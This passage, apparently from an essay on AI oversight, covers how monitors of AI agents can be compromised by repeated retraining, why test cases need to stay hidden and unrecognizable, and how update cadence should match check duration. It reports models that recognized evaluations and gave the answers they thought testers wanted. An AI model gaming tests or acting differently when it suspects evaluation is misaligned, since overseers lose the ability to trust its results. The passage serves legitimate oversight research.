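A check stays outside the loop only while the loop can't influence it. If a company retrains its monitor until a version passes, and each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass within 20 attempts. The test cases therefore need replacing, whoever trains the monitor shouldn't see them, and the agents shouldn't be able to recognize them as tests. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models interpreted a stated grader preference as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, recommends auditing checkpoints during training as well as after deployment.

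Updates should also be slower because outside checks take time. Showing that one gain of 0.6 is below 1 took about 1,100 dangerous actions with known answers in each of two conditions, or about 2,200 in total. A company that can plant 550 a week needs four weeks for that measurement. If it retrains the monitor every week, it will replace each version before it knows that version's gain, so the time between revisions should be at least as long as the check.
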